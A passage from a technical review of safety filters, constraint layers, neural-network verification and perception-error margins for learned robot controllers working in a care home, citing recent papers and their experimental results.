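The usual fallback action is to stop, but a robot carrying a full cup can't brake as hard as one with an empty gripper. Under steady braking at rate $a$, the surface of a liquid tilts to a slope of $a/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second squared, tea in a cup 8 cm wide rises about 0.8 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. If the tea is 0.5 cm below the rim, the robot has to keep its braking below about 1.2 metres per second squared. Stopping from 1 m/s then takes 0.41 metres, compared with 0.25 metres at the harder braking rate. The safe set therefore depends on what the robot is carrying, and a filter tuned for an empty gripper could keep the arm from hitting the resident but still let the robot spill tea on them.

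Stopping safely is harder for a walking robot. Lunardi and colleagues define safety as being able to reach a state in which the robot can remain at rest. An arm bolted to a table can remain at rest in almost any position, but a humanoid may fall if its joints freeze in mid-step. Its fallback action has to be a movement, such as finishing the step and standing on both feet. If that takes half a second at 0.8 m/s, the filter has to allow for another 0.4 metres of travel. Lunardi and colleagues leave legged robots to future work and expect the abrupt changes when feet meet the ground to be especially difficult.

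Engineers therefore need to prepare a fallback action for each kind of situation and compute the safe set for that action. A robot holding a hot pan might lower the pan onto the nearest clear surface, while one helping a resident to stand should probably hold still and keep supporting them.

### When the robot gets stuck

A safety filter can prevent collisions but leave the robot stuck before it reaches its goal. In the one-dimensional example, if the network keeps proposing 0.6 m/s towards the resident, the robot creeps up to the 0.3-metre limit and stays there. The filter picks the safe command nearest to the network's proposal, and when the network directs the robot straight at an obstacle, that command may be to stop. To go around the obstacle, the robot would have to move away from its goal for a while, which requires planning.

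Jung and colleagues observed milder cases in the task with the can. The filter repeatedly rejected the network's unsafe plans until an acceptable one came up, so episodes took almost twice as many steps as without the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues report failures in which the network repeatedly tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. For one group of tasks, their filter lowered the overall success rate from 49.5 to 39 per cent, although safe success rose from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent.

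The robot can at least detect that it is stuck. If the filter has been cutting commands for ten seconds and the robot has barely moved, it can request a new task plan or call a care worker. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot in a state where its original plan no longer works, so the robot needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help.

### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar situations

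Even when the filter pushes the robot towards a way around an obstacle, the network may not be able to continue from there, because it learned from demonstrations that mostly follow the direct route. If the filter moves the gripper 20 cm to the left to pass a vase, the cameras show the table from a position that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the network's next proposals become unreliable.

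Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect and tested a remedy. A physical arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the shortest path. They used π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, another vision-language-action model. For each task, every version of a network learned from 200 demonstrations. Of these, 50 were the same ordinary ones for all versions, and the other 150 followed one of three patterns:

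- more ordinary demonstrations along the direct route,
- varied demonstrations without a blocking obstacle, in which the arm took curved paths or kept to the left or right, or
- avoidance demonstrations, in which it passed a blocking obstacle above, to the left or to the right.

The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
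|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the robots trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in every trial, though π0.5 completed the sponge task in 30 per cent of trials and closed the drawer in 45 per cent. The filter's corrections ended the collisions but cut both success rates to 5 per cent. Training on the varied demonstrations restored the network's ability to do the tasks, although nobody had shown the robot how to avoid an obstacle. This is useful for a care home, where staff can't predict what will be in the robot's way.

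All versions had the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from their variety. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two remedies still achieved safe success rates of 50 and 60 per cent on the sponge task, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary data. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. Training π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer raised its safe success rate on the drawer task from 5 to 65 per cent.

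Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the robot encounters under the filter, if the added demonstrations resemble those situations more than the ordinary ones do. They can't check this condition beforehand, because the situations depend on the network, the filter and the room. The evidence therefore has to come from the trials. Each figure is based on 20 trials, so the differences between the two remedies could be due to chance.

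Alternatively, the filter can be limited to slowing the robot along the path the network chose. The robot then stays in positions similar to those in the network's training data, but it can't get around anything that blocks the path. Another option is to apply the constraints while the network is still generating its action.

π0.5 still needed the filter after the varied training. None of the 240 filtered trials in the table ended in a collision. When the team switched the filter off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of trials after varied training and 65 per cent after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

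## Building limits into the network itself

An external safety filter can correct a motion in ways that were absent from the network's training. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by building the correction into the network before training, usually as its last layer. The network then learns under the same limits that apply when the robot operates, and its output stays within them whatever weights training produces.

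One line of arithmetic can keep a single output within a range. Suppose a joint may turn from 0 to 2.8 radians. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so a last layer that outputs $1.4 + 1.4\tanh z$ keeps the joint in range for every raw value $z$. This method doesn't work for limits that involve several outputs at once, such as a cap on the combined speed of two joints.

A projection layer can handle those. It replaces the raw output with the nearest permitted one, using the same kind of quadratic program as a CBF filter, but it does this during training too. Say the speeds of two joints may add up to at most 1.0, and the raw output is 0.8 and 0.6. The sum is 0.4 too high, and the nearest permitted pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Training can still adjust the weights because a program can calculate how a small change in the raw output would change the corrected pair.

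HardNet, one design of this kind, can replace the quadratic program with a formula when the limits are linear. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) explains that the formula requires the limits to be independent of one another, so there can be no more limits than outputs. A robot that plans ahead soon exceeds that number. For example, if the network outputs 50 future positions for a joint, and each position has a permitted range and each change between consecutive positions has a cap, there are 99 limits on 50 outputs.

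### Shortening the steps that generate a motion

Ma and colleagues developed ActSafeGuard for networks such as π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which often produced actions outside the robot's joint limits when trained only on demonstrations that stayed within those limits. The method works inside flow matching, which these networks use to turn random numbers into a chunk of actions.

To train such a network, a program takes a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and a block of random numbers $x_0$ and mixes them in varying proportions:

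$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to output the direction from the random numbers to the demonstration, $x_1 - x_0$. For one joint with a random start of 0.2 and a demonstrated position of 0.9, the halfway mixture is 0.55 and the correct direction is 0.7. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the planner starts from new random numbers and follows the network's directions in a fixed number of small steps, 10 for π0.5 and 20 for Fast-WAM in these experiments.

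ActSafeGuard shortens any step that would cross a limit. Each limit has the form $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, and $d$ is the step that the network proposes from the current point $x_k$. The layer calculates

$$\alpha = \min_{i:\ a_i^\top d > 0} \frac{b_i - a_i^\top x_k}{a_i^\top d}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \min(1, \alpha)\, d.$$

The numerator is the room left before limit $i$, and the denominator is how much room the full step would use. If a joint value is 0.8, its limit is 1.0 and the proposed step is 0.5, then $\alpha = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The layer scales the step to 0.2, so the value lands exactly on the limit.

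Induction over the steps proves that the finished motion obeys every limit. The program draws the random start only from permitted values, so $x_0$ is permitted. Suppose $x_k$ is permitted. A limit that the next step does not approach still holds afterwards. For a limit that it does approach, the scaling factor is at most the room left divided by the room the full step would use, so the scaled step uses at most the room left. Therefore $x_{k+1}$ is also permitted, and by induction so is the last point, which is the motion the robot carries out.

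The induction assumes that the robot starts within its limits, which may not be true. Suppose someone has pushed a joint to 1.3, past its limit of 1.0, and the joint can move by at most 0.1 per action. Its next position would have to be at most 1.0 and at least 1.2, which is impossible. The robot then needs a fallback action from outside the network.

### How the network learns to follow a limit

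Scaling shortens the whole step, including parts that broke no limit. If a second joint is at 0.3 and its proposed step of 0.2 keeps it well within its limit, projection would put the two joints at 1.0 and 0.5. ActSafeGuard scales both steps by 0.4, which puts them at 1.0 and 0.38. If the next proposal points even slightly past the first joint's limit, $\alpha$ is zero and neither joint moves. A network that keeps proposing steps past the limit would therefore get stuck partway through generating its motion.

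Training can teach the network to aim along the limit instead. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two proposed steps, the shortened step is

$$\Delta = \Big(0.2,\ 0.2\,\frac{d_2}{d_1}\Big).$$

The limit fixes the first part, so changing the weights slightly cannot push the step across. The second part still depends on the direction. If the demonstration has the second joint moving further, training raises $d_2$ relative to $d_1$, and the end point slides along the limit towards the demonstrated one. For any number of joints, a small change $\delta d$ in the proposal changes the shortened step by

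$$\delta\Delta = \alpha\Big(I - \frac{d\,a^\top}{a^\top d}\Big)\,\delta d,$$

where $a$ belongs to the limit that the step reaches first. Multiplying the right-hand side by $a^\top$ gives zero, which means that the change has no component across the limit.

Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the network as if the scaling factor did not depend on the weights. The layer still kept every step within the limits, but success at placing a shoe, with limits on both position and speed, fell from 98 to 3 per cent. Success at placing a cup, with position limits only, fell from 97 to 95 per cent. Speed limits link each action to the ones before and after it, which probably explains why ignoring the dependence during training reduced success so much more on the shoe task.

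### Results against projection and truncation

The team compared ActSafeGuard with three other ways of enforcing the limits. Their version of projection is applied only after training and moves the values back into the permitted region at each generating step. Truncation clips the chunk after the network has finished generating it. GaugeFlow maps the permitted region onto a ball and trains the network there, which works only if the region never changes. All four methods kept every step within the limits, so the table gives task success, averaged over four simulated tasks with 100 episodes each.

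| Method | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed | Fast-WAM, position limits | Fast-WAM, position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 75.25% | 75.25% | 83.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection | 74.75% | 76.25% | 76.25% | 75.50% |
| Truncation | 77.25% | 76.75% | 79.50% | 81.75% |
| GaugeFlow | 75.00% | – | 77.25% | – |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 81.50% | 82.00% | 83.00% |

Under position limits, ActSafeGuard raised mean success from 75.25 to 80.25 per cent on π0.5, while success on Fast-WAM fell from 83.25 to 82.00 per cent. An appendix to the paper swaps the Fast-WAM results for the two kinds of limit, which would make the drop 0.25 points, but either drop is too small to distinguish from no change. The five-point gain on π0.5 is about 2.4 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so it is probably not just chance, but all of it came from two tasks, hanging up a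 mug (21 to 34 per cent) and placing a cup (90 to 97). It is safer to conclude that the limits reduce success little or not at all than that they improve it. The comparison also does not show whether ActSafeGuard would outperform a projection layer that had been in place during training.

In a trial with a physical arm, the robot used a magnet to guide a ball along a track, and its gripper had to stay inside an L-shaped corridor. With the protected network, the gripper stayed inside and the robot succeeded in all five runs. The gripper left the corridor when the robot used the unprotected network, which succeeded in four of five runs.

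The layer enforces whatever speed limits it is given. Ma and colleagues took them from the largest movements in the demonstrations. For the shoe task, eleven of the twelve joints got limits between 0.02 and 0.33 radians per control step, while the twelfth got 3.98 radians, or about 228 degrees. That last limit restricts almost nothing, but a reader could not tell this from a report of 100 per cent compliance.

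### A buffer that the robot cannot cross

A rule about the diary concerns where the arm ends up, which depends on both the commands and how the robot responds to them. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) shows how to guarantee a limit on the robot's state without equations for its behaviour. Let $y$ be how far the gripper has advanced towards the diary, with a limit of 0.50 metres. The researchers define a buffer just before the limit, say from 0.45 to 0.50 metres, and train a network that makes the gripper retreat, or at least stop advancing, everywhere in the buffer.

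The buffer contains infinitely many states, so nobody can test them all. However, many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases. An earlier algorithm called POLICE adjusts each layer so that no crease passes through a chosen region. The control policy is then affine there, meaning each command is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. An affine function on a region with straight edges takes its highest value at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region.

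The robot's own behaviour is usually not affine, so the check needs a margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of an affine approximation to the robot's behaviour in the buffer. The condition at every corner $v$ is

$$\dot y(v) \le -2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ metres per second, the gripper must retreat at 0.04 m/s or more at each corner. The approximation may be off by up to 0.02 m/s, so the approximate retreat speed there is at least 0.02 m/s. Because everything in the approximation is affine, that minimum holds throughout the buffer. Subtracting the error again leaves a real retreat speed of at least zero. The gripper therefore cannot advance through the buffer, which it would have to cross to reach the diary.

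Engineers can do this without equations if they have a simulator or a robot to try actions on. But the guarantee fails if the robot doesn't respond the same way each time or if the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is too low. The buffer must also be wider than the distance the robot can cover between two commands. At 1 m/s and 20 commands per second, that distance is 5 cm, so a gripper could cross a 4 cm buffer between commands.

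Bouvier's *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"* (2024) gives results for a simulated arm with seven joints over 500 episodes. The arm reached its target in 93.4 per cent of episodes and never broke the constraint. An arm that had learned an approximate barrier function always reached the target, but did so without a violation in only 86.2 per cent of episodes. When the researchers kept the affine buffer but removed the penalty for violations from training, only 41.6 per cent of episodes were free of violations. Making the network affine therefore makes the condition easy to check, but training must still produce a network that satisfies it.

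The number of corners also limits the method. A box-shaped buffer in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, so ten state variables give 1,024. A humanoid with 28 joints has at least 56 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its buffer would have at least 72 quadrillion corners.

The original method also assumes that a command changes $\dot y$ immediately. This is true of a robot that accepts speed commands, but a heavy arm keeps moving after its motors start to brake. In a follow-up, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extended the buffer to include speed. The permitted speed of approach shrinks to zero at the limit:

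$$\dot y \le \beta\,(y_{\max} - y).$$

This has the same form as the condition in a CBF filter, but the trained network satisfies it without a filter. The guarantee covers only motions that enter the buffer slowly enough. The tests used a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

### Layers that keep a way to stop

Two methods from 2026 return to projection and assume that engineers do have a model of the robot. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, first train a backup policy that brings the robot quickly to a small region near rest, where a simple controller provably keeps it. At each moment, the program simulates the backup for a time $T$ and calculates

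$$h(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} h_S(\Phi(x,t)),\ h_B(\Phi(x,T))\Big\}.$$

Here $\Phi(x,t)$ is the state the backup would reach after time $t$, $h_S$ is the distance to the nearest violation, and $h_B$ measures how far inside the resting region the robot ends up. If a robot needs 0.25 metres to stop and the limit is 0.4 metres ahead, its smallest distance to the limit during the simulated stop is 0.15 metres.

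A projection layer then allows only commands that keep such a stop available, and the team trains the main network through this layer. The backup's own command always qualifies, so there is always at least one permitted command. The learned backup doesn't need to be certified, because the simulation tests it from every state the robot visits. Yun and colleagues report no violations for a vehicle keeping to its lane or for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables flying loops, and higher performance than the methods they compared. The proof requires known dynamics without random disturbance, so it doesn't cover a wet plate slipping in the gripper.

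A single projection also needs a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a vase stands between 0.4 and 0.6 metres along the table, the gripper may be on either side but not in between, so the permitted region is not convex. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides such a region into convex pieces. A second network estimates which piece is nearest, and the layer projects the output onto that piece. If the estimate is wrong, the gripper may take the longer way round the vase, but it still ends up in a permitted place. So far the method has results only for double integrators, simple models of a mass that a motor pushes along a line or across a plane.

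### Proving limits for a finished network

Engineers can also train an ordinary network, then try to prove that it obeys a limit. A program called a verifier takes the network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It either proves the claim for every input in the range, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

A toy network shows how this works. It sets a robot's speed from the distance $x$ to the nearest person, between 0 and 1 metre:

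$$\text{speed} = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5).$$

To check that the speed never exceeds 0.8 m/s, the verifier bounds each term separately. Where the resulting bound is too loose, it splits the range and repeats the process.

| Distance | First term at most | Second term at least | Speed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 1 | 0 | 1, too loose |
| 0 to 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 1 | 0 | 1, too loose |
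| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The three ranges that pass cover every distance, so the proof is complete. Leading verifiers use tighter bounds and check many pieces at once on graphics processors, but the number of pieces can still grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how well such programs performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The control networks ranged from 275 parameters, for a flying robot, to about 203,000, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The largest network of any kind was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Fast-WAM has about 6 billion, roughly 30,000 times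 as many as the largest control network.

Verifiers are programs too, and can give wrong answers. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-place program. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent, had none. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers also output proofs that a separate program could check.

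A claim about a whole motion is harder to prove than a claim about one output, because the verifier must combine the network with a model of the robot. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists the properties that α,β-CROWN can certify this way, including that a robot settles at its target or stays in a safe set. The model may be an approximation. For the 275-parameter controller, it is a second small network that imitates the physics of flight, so the proof applies only to the approximated physics. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that such exact methods are hard to scale to many state variables and deeper networks.

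*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization* (2025) calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. It proves instead that a small tracking controller keeps the robot close to the planner's path, and leaves the planner itself unverified. Engineers can then check that path against the constraint, with a margin for tracking error.

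Retraining voids a proof because the proof applies only to the exact weights that were verified. If an update changed the weight of the second term in the toy network from 1 to 0.3, the robot would move at 0.85 m/s at a distance of 1 metre. Someone has to rerun the verifier after every update, just as they have to recheck the corners in POLICEd RL. A projection or scaling layer needs no new proof because its guarantee doesn't depend on the weights.

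### What a permitted command can still do

The joint limits in ActSafeGuard do not protect the diary, because the elbow can sweep it off the table while every joint stays within its range. Engineers would have to work out which combinations of joint angles keep the whole arm clear of the diary. Those combinations form a curved region that is usually not convex and that changes whenever someone moves the diary. A convex limit, such as keeping the whole arm over the left half of the table, is easier to enforce, but then the robot cannot reach the plates on the right.

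Motors also follow commands imperfectly. If a shoulder joint overshoots by 0.02 radians, an elbow half a metre away ends up 1 cm beyond its permitted position, so the limit in the layer has to be stricter than the real one. Checking commanded positions also doesn't cover the path between them. In an L-shaped corridor, two consecutive positions can both lie inside while the straight line between them passes through the wall at the inner corner.

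The layer is part of the planner's software, so an update could accidentally leave it out and remove the protection without any visible sign. A separate program between the network and the motors can check each command against the same limits, which takes 24 comparisons for twelve joints. This program never has to act while the layer works, so a single intervention is reason enough to stop the robot and look for the fault.

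## Connecting constraints to what the robot perceives

A program can check every command correctly and still protect the wrong object. The constraint about the diary contains a symbol or a set of coordinates, and another part of the system must decide which object on the table the symbol refers to and where that object is. Roboticists call this step grounding, and they usually use a trained network that interprets camera images to do it. The whole system therefore follows the rule only with some probability, even if every other part is exact.

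Suppose the checker never makes a mistake and lets the robot move an object only if a classifier has labelled it as not private. If the classifier recognises 98 per cent of private objects, the checker will approve moving any of the other 2 per cent, so the robot can break the rule "do not move private objects". The share of private objects it actually moves depends on how often the planner tries to move those that the classifier has missed.

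If the care home clears 60 tables a day and each has one private object on it, the classifier misses about 438 objects a year. A planner that has learned to leave nine out of ten private objects alone would reduce violations to about 44, but only if its errors are independent of the classifier's. They probably aren't, because if the classifier mistakes a notebook for scrap paper, the planner is likely to do the same.

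### Refusing when unsure

Most classifiers output a score, which here would be the estimated probability that an object is private. Engineers can decide how low the score must be before the robot may move the object. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 private objects and 9,000 others.

| Robot moves an object if its privacy score is below | Private objects moved | Other objects left behind |
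|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3,600 |

Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents 15 violations but causes 720 needless refusals, or 48 for each violation prevented. Lowering it again to 0.05 prevents four more violations but causes 2,700 more needless refusals, or 675 for each. A care worker can clear a plate left on the table in a few seconds, so even the lowest limit may be justified for diaries and letters. But if the robot asks someone each time instead of leaving the object, the lowest limit produces 216 needless questions a day across 60 tables with nine other objects on each, and staff would probably start to say yes without looking.

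Current models are well short of 98 per cent. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues hid a sensitive item, such as a medical record, in simulated scenes with up to 20 objects and asked the models to list everything sensitive. With only one set of views, the models missed more sensitive items and flagged more harmless ones as clutter increased. With up to three rounds of closer views, most models found about 80 per cent of the sensitive items regardless of clutter, but several still flagged more harmless objects as clutter increased. People made almost no errors on the same scenes, so the images contained enough information.

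A camera image often doesn't show who owns an object. Ma, Deng and colleagues tested whether a system can learn this by watching people (*Observing Quietly, Assisting Precisely*, 2026). They filmed nine people in shared rooms and collected 519 questions such as "Where is my cup?" The system had to mark the right cup in a new image or answer that it wasn't there. An AI agent that received the video and the image directly scored 4.0 out of 100. A system that first built a record of people and their belongings, then matched objects against it, scored 30.3. The score also penalises imprecise outlines, so 30.3 doesn't mean the system identified only 30 per cent of the objects. But ownership is clearly hard to learn this way, and a robot could not keep such a record in a care home that forbids it to store images from residents' rooms. Ownership also doesn't settle what is private, as the newspaper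 example shows.

### What must be right before the proof applies

AEGIS is an early safety filter for vision-language-action models, and its collision-avoidance layer comes with a mathematical proof. As Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *VLSA*, several steps come before the part that the proof covers:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
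2. A detector looks for that object in the image, and the system keeps the region with the highest confidence.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the region into a cloud of points in space.
4. A program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
5. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid represents the end of the arm.
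6. A control barrier function (CBF) filter corrects each command so that the two ellipsoids never touch.

The theorem assumes that the first five steps have worked and that each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. It then guarantees that the end of the arm will not hit that one obstacle. It does not cover a second obstacle, the elbow or an object in the gripper.

The team created SafeLIBERO to test AEGIS, and the developers of later filters also used it. SafeLIBERO has 16 tasks in two versions each, and the team ran each version 50 times, for 1,600 episodes. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.69 to 77.85 per cent. It also raised task success from 50.88 to 68.13 per cent, partly because an obstacle that the robot knocks over can fall on the target and make the task impossible. The robot could move its gripper in any direction but not rotate it.

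About 350 episodes with AEGIS still included a collision. Hu and colleagues give four possible reasons. Three are errors in perception or in processing its results. The model may name the wrong obstacle, the detector may mark the wrong region, or the filtering may remove real parts of the obstacle, such as a mug's handle, and leave the ellipsoid too small. The fourth is that a part of the arm outside the ellipsoid may hit something, which could happen even with perfect cameras.

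The paper does not break down the collisions by cause. If each of the four causes occurred independently in 6 per cent of episodes and always led to a collision, 78 per cent of episodes would be free of collisions ($0.94^4$). So no single part has to be very unreliable to produce a rate like the one AEGIS achieved. There may also be other causes. For example, AEGIS does not model a bowl held in the gripper, but the test counts any movement of the obstacle as a collision, including when the bowl nudges a milk carton.

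Other tests confirm that perception is only part of the problem. Agarwal reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO and measured collisions in 30.75 per cent of episodes, compared with 27.00 per cent for a filter that also covers the wrist and forearm. Giving that filter exact information about a moving hazard prevented only a few more collisions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that predicts the results of each action with an exact simulator. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of robot model and benchmark, but in one combination the share rose from 40.4 to only 63.4 per cent.

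### Context, history and recovery

Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot can lose its protection even when every component works as designed, such as when it misreads the context. In their desk-lamp example, the robot may fail to notice that the cord has caught on the pitcher, which is an error of grounding. If it notices the snag but still pulls the pitcher down, the fault lies instead in predicting the result, forming the constraint or enforcing it.

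When the cord is partly hidden, the researchers want the robot to look from another side or ask someone. If the robot still can't tell, it should keep a constraint that is safe in every remaining case, or leave the lamp where it is. On the care-home table, a robot that can't see whether the newspaper is on top of the diary should assume the two might move together.

Information about past events can also be missing or out of date. Suppose the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is called away while rinsing it, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task log may contain the word "cleaned". Tsai and colleagues want the ban on using the cloth to remain until the robot has checked that same cloth or someone with the authority has lifted the ban. A "private" label must likewise stay with the diary when a newspaper covers it, someone carries it to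 another table, or the robot starts a new task.

Finally, the robot may recognise a danger too late to respond safely. Tsai and colleagues cite a trial in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot that does not notice that a cup is full will therefore start braking too late.

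The paper contains thought experiments and a research agenda but no new experiments. It deals with physical harm and covers privacy breaches only when they lead to injury or damage. It cites CORE, a system that works out rules from what a mobile robot sees, as evidence that robots misread context.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe how CORE turns an image into a constraint. A vision-language model writes short rules, for example that the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones is unsafe. A second network finds the sign or cones in the image, and a depth camera places the resulting areas on a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. For each cell, the system counts how many measurements have marked it as safe or unsafe and calculates

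$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

A CBF filter then keeps the robot in cells where this value is at least 0.5. With that threshold, a cell counts as safe even if four out of ten measurements marked it as dangerous. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude that cell, but also many harmless ones because of a few bad measurements.

The team tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in 30 trials. In 15 of them, the robot's controller was heading somewhere it should not go, and CORE had to stop it. In the other 15, the route was acceptable, and CORE had to leave it alone. CORE succeeded in 13 trials of each kind. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model wrote a rule that was too strict, which blocked a permitted route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. The filter never failed to enforce a correctly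 placed boundary, though 30 trials are too few to rule out an enforcement failure rate of several per cent. CORE also has an easier control problem than AEGIS, because it steers a single body across a floor and doesn't have to keep an arm's elbow clear of obstacles.

Timing caused some failures too. CORE's proof assumes that the robot detects a forbidden area before entering it, but the vision-language model takes about four seconds per image, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers two metres in that time. In two of 60 simulated trials, the model missed a rule when it was needed and recognised it too late. The team therefore gives a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90 per cent of journeys stay out of unsafe areas, provided the estimated detection rates are right.

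### Margins for sensing error

If engineers know the largest possible measurement error, they can restore a proof about distances by adding a margin. Let $\hat d$ be the measured distance to a resident who is sitting still and $e$ the largest error. The true distance is then at least $\hat d - e$. With a minimum distance of 0.3 metres and a gain of 2 per second, as in the earlier safety filter, the speed limit becomes

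$$u \le 2\,(\hat d - e - 0.3).$$

If the measured distance is 0.5 metres and the error can be up to 8 cm, the highest permitted speed falls from 0.4 to 0.24 metres per second. The robot then obeys the original limit even if the resident is only 0.42 metres away. Enforcement is certain again, under the added assumption that the error never exceeds 8 cm.

That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains that filters of this kind guarantee safety when the perception error has a fixed bound, and it develops an adaptive method for measurements unlike those in the training data. Low sun on a glossy table could produce such measurements. A margin also corrects only errors in an object's position. If the classifier mistakes the diary for a magazine, the robot will pick it up however wide the margin is.

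### Calibrated prediction sets

Conformal prediction derives a margin from recorded errors instead of an assumed maximum. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) uses it to predict where moving obstacles will be. Engineers first record $n$ prediction errors in situations like those the robot will face, and sort them from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin $q$ is the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error $S$ then satisfies

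$$\Pr(S \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4.2 cm, the true position will be within 4.2 cm of the prediction at least 95 per cent of the time.

The formula requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The formula works for any prediction method and any distribution of errors. It fails if conditions change, for example if engineers record the errors in an office and then use the robot in a care home.

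Very low failure rates need a lot of data, because $\alpha$ cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded errors. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates its estimates of a person's joint positions to 99.99 per cent, which takes at least 9,999 recorded errors. The resulting regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a standard model that assumes only a maximum speed for body parts, so a robot could work closer to people.

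In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) apply the method to ellipsoids like those in AEGIS. For each obstacle in a calibration set, they calculate how much the fitted ellipsoid has to grow to enclose all the obstacle's true points. They take the required quantile of these factors, $\Delta$, and enlarge every new ellipsoid by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ along each axis. If $\Delta = 1.44$, each axis becomes 20 per cent longer. This would restore, with a chosen probability, one assumption of the AEGIS theorem, that the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle. It does not help with an obstacle that the vision-language model failed to name. The team has so far tested its method only in simulation.

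*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that the probability in these guarantees is an average over situations and may not hold in a particular scene. If the robot clears 90 per cent of its tables in daylight and the rest at dusk, and the margin holds for 99 per cent of the daylight tables, it needs to hold for only 59 per cent of the dusk tables to reach 95 per cent overall. The guarantee also covers only the objects and moments included in the calibration. A simple way to cover 20 future steps together at 95 per cent is to calibrate each step at 99.75 per cent, which makes the margins larger.

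A margin's true coverage also depends on which errors happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 95 per cent, about one calibration set in ten will produce a margin whose true coverage is below 92 per cent. Larger sets reduce this variation. A wide margin can leave the robot with no permitted route. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for moving through crowds, therefore checks a normal plan and a contingency plan, and brakes if neither passes.

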